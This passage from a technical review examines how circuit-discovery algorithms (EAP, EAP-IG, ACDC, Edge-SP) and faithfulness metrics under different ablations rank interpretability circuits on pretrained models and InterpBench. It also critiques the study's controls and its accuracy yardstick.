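| Docstring | 34.00% | 27.93% | 34.50% | 35.99% | 37.19% |
| Acronym | 87.67% | 84.26% | 83.00% | 85.50% | 33.12% |
| InterpBench, average | 99.01% | 86.68% | 99.95% | 97.85% | 98.22% |

EAP-IG came first on all ten InterpBench models and matched or beat the built-in circuit on each. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues found ACDC slightly ahead of EAP-IG on InterpBench, but they scored circuits by their overlap with the built-in circuit rather than by their output. EAP's low average comes from two models, where it scored 59.07% and 25.82%.

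The ranking is much less stable on the pretrained models. Edge-SP scores best on Greater-Than and Docstring and worst on IOI and Acronym. All the Docstring circuits, including the one found by hand, disagree with the model on most prompts, so ranking first there means little. The averages count each distinct circuit once, no matter how often an algorithm returned it. On Acronym, 30 runs of EAP-IG produced only four distinct circuits.

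Bayat Makou and colleagues found a much larger gap in the opposite direction. On Pythia models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. They suggest that picking edges one by one can leave a circuit disconnected. But Geng and colleagues also picked the highest-scoring edges, so the task or the other discovery settings must explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

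#### Misranking

The main experiment tests whether a faithfulness score ranks two circuits in the same order as $Q$. Geng and colleagues scored each circuit on a separate set of 100 prompts, using KL divergence under resample, mean and zero ablation. They compared pairs of circuits that had the same size and came from the same algorithm, and counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the lower $Q$ had the better faithfulness score.

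| Algorithm | Pretrained: resample | Mean | Zero | InterpBench: resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 7.2% | 10.8% | 29.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 51.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 16.2% | 15.4% | 38.9% |

Among the pretrained models' pairs, 15.5% have equal $Q$ and can't count as misranked, so random guessing would misrank about 42%. Across all four algorithms, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs with resample ablation, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. Under zero ablation, it was barely better than guessing at identifying which of two discovered circuits had the higher $Q$.

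Many of the errors under resample ablation involve tiny differences in $Q$. In the pretrained models, the median misranked pair differs by 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of 959 differ by 5 points or more. On IOI, $Q$ comes from 300 test runs (100 prompts with three sources each), so 0.67 points corresponds to two answers. A different sample of test prompts could easily reverse such a pair. This may partly explain EAP-IG's high error rate on the pretrained models, since its circuits for IOI and Greater-Than are nearly all good and differ little from one another.

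Geng and colleagues compared circuits of more varied quality, which they made without a discovery algorithm. They replaced between one component and 75% of the components in each reference circuit with others, keeping the size constant. On the four pretrained tasks, KL divergence with resample ablation misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits. With zero ablation it misranked 18.6% to 53.4%, and about two thirds of those errors involved a difference of at least 5 points in $Q$, so most were not near-ties.

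#### Three metrics with similar error rates

Geng and colleagues then scored the same circuits by logit difference and probability difference. The discovered circuits and their $Q$ values did not change.

| Metric | Pretrained: resample | Mean | Zero | InterpBench: resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| Logit difference | 16.4% | 27.0% | 38.2% | 21.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
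| Probability difference | 17.6% | 30.4% | 39.9% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 26.9% |

On the pretrained models, the type of ablation affects the error rate far more than the metric does. On InterpBench, logit difference does worse than the other two metrics except under zero ablation. This may be because it is defined as the logit of the right answer minus the average logit of all the other classes, and a higher value always counts as better, which rewards circuits that overshoot the model's own logit difference. Measuring closeness to that value might have worked better.

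Metrics with similar error rates can still rank the same two circuits differently. On the pretrained models, the researchers made 15,948 comparisons, counting each pair once per ablation. All three metrics misranked the pair in 1,354 of them, and one or two metrics did so in another 6,869. Changing only the metric therefore changes the order of the two circuits in at least 43% of the comparisons. On InterpBench, the share is at least 27%.

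#### Discovered circuits against the hand-found one

The researchers also paired every discovered circuit with the reference circuit for its task. These pairs give the clearest rank reversals in the study because a group of circuits can move past the reference in the ranking at once. The table shows the number of misranked pairs for IOI, out of 30 for each algorithm.

| Algorithm | KL: resample | KL: mean | KL: zero | Logit difference: resample | Logit difference: mean | Logit difference: zero |
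|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| EAP-IG | 23 | 23 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 23 |
| ACDC | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Edge-SP | 0 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Since $Q$ is fixed, a pair misranked in only one of two columns has changed order between them. For ACDC, switching from resample to mean ablation reverses all 30 pairs if the metric is KL divergence and none if it is logit difference. With zero ablation, switching from KL divergence to logit difference reverses all 30. On Greater-Than, the same change of metric reverses all 30 ACDC pairs under each of the three ablations. On that task, the order agrees with $Q$ for logit difference under zero ablation and for KL divergence under resample and mean ablation.

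The 30 reversals are not independent, because every pair includes the same hand-found reference circuit. If that circuit's score shifts relative to the group, all the pairs change together. But a researcher asking whether an algorithm's circuit is better than the hand-found one would make this same comparison, and the answer depends on the scoring.

The order of the algorithms is harder to infer from the counts. EAP-IG's figures are always 4 or 23, which would make sense if 23 of its circuits have a lower $Q$ than the reference, four have a higher one, three tie, and each setting puts the entire group on one side of the reference. In that case, KL divergence with resample ablation ranks EAP-IG's circuits above the reference and the other three algorithms' below it. With mean ablation, EAP-IG's and ACDC's circuits both rank above the reference, and which of the two is ahead can't be determined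 from the counts.

The misranking rates don't show whether rankings of algorithms are reliable either, because both circuits in each pair come from the same algorithm. They show that a score is an unreliable guide to choosing among, for example, 30 EAP-IG circuits. An algorithm's average score could still be reliable if the errors cancel out, or unreliable if a setting consistently favours one algorithm's circuits. Testing this would require the average score of each algorithm's circuits under all nine combinations of metric and ablation.

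#### Restoring some of the normal signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit receive replaced signals from outside it, so they compute under conditions that don't occur in the normal model, and this affects some circuits more than others. To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs that KL divergence misranked on two separate sets of prompts and whose $Q$ differed by at least 0.5 points. They then restored the model's normal signals on some edges outside the circuits and scored the pairs again.

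They grouped the edges by receiving component and tried random selections of groups, ten at each of five sizes from 80% down to 5%. If a selection corrected the order on one set of prompts, they checked it on the other. At least one selection passed both tests for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 misranked under resample ablation. For 60 pairs, a selection of the 5% size was enough, typically a single receiving component with 17 edges.

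This shows that the order of two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside them. It is weaker evidence that context distortion caused the errors. Each pair had up to 50 attempts, and if two circuits have similar scores, almost any disturbance might swap them. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to 100 correctly ranked pairs and count how often restoring signals makes the order wrong. The check on new prompts rules out selections that worked only by chance on the first set, but it doesn't rule out that almost any disturbance could have swapped the circuits.

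#### The yardstick

Calling circuits "misranked" assumes that $Q$ orders them correctly, but $Q$ has its own settings. It always uses resample ablation, as do some of the faithfulness scores, while others use mean or zero ablation. This mismatch could explain part of the rise in errors from 18.0% to 27.6% and 41.2%. If $Q$ had used zero ablation, scores with resample ablation might have looked unreliable instead. The comparison between ablations is therefore not evidence that resample ablation gives the most accurate scores. $Q$ is also subject to context distortion, since it too replaces the signals from outside the circuit.

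The errors under resample ablation don't have this problem, but they depend on $Q$, which, unlike KL divergence, counts only whether the top answer is the same. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 55% and 45%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 95% and 5%. The first circuit has a KL divergence of 0.007 and the wrong top answer, while the second has a KL divergence of 0.69 and the right one. Geng and colleagues would count this pair as misranked by KL divergence, although the first circuit's probabilities are much closer to the model's. They acknowledge that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. Measuring $Q$ under mean and zero ablation as well would show which of the reversals depend on the type of ablation used to measure it.
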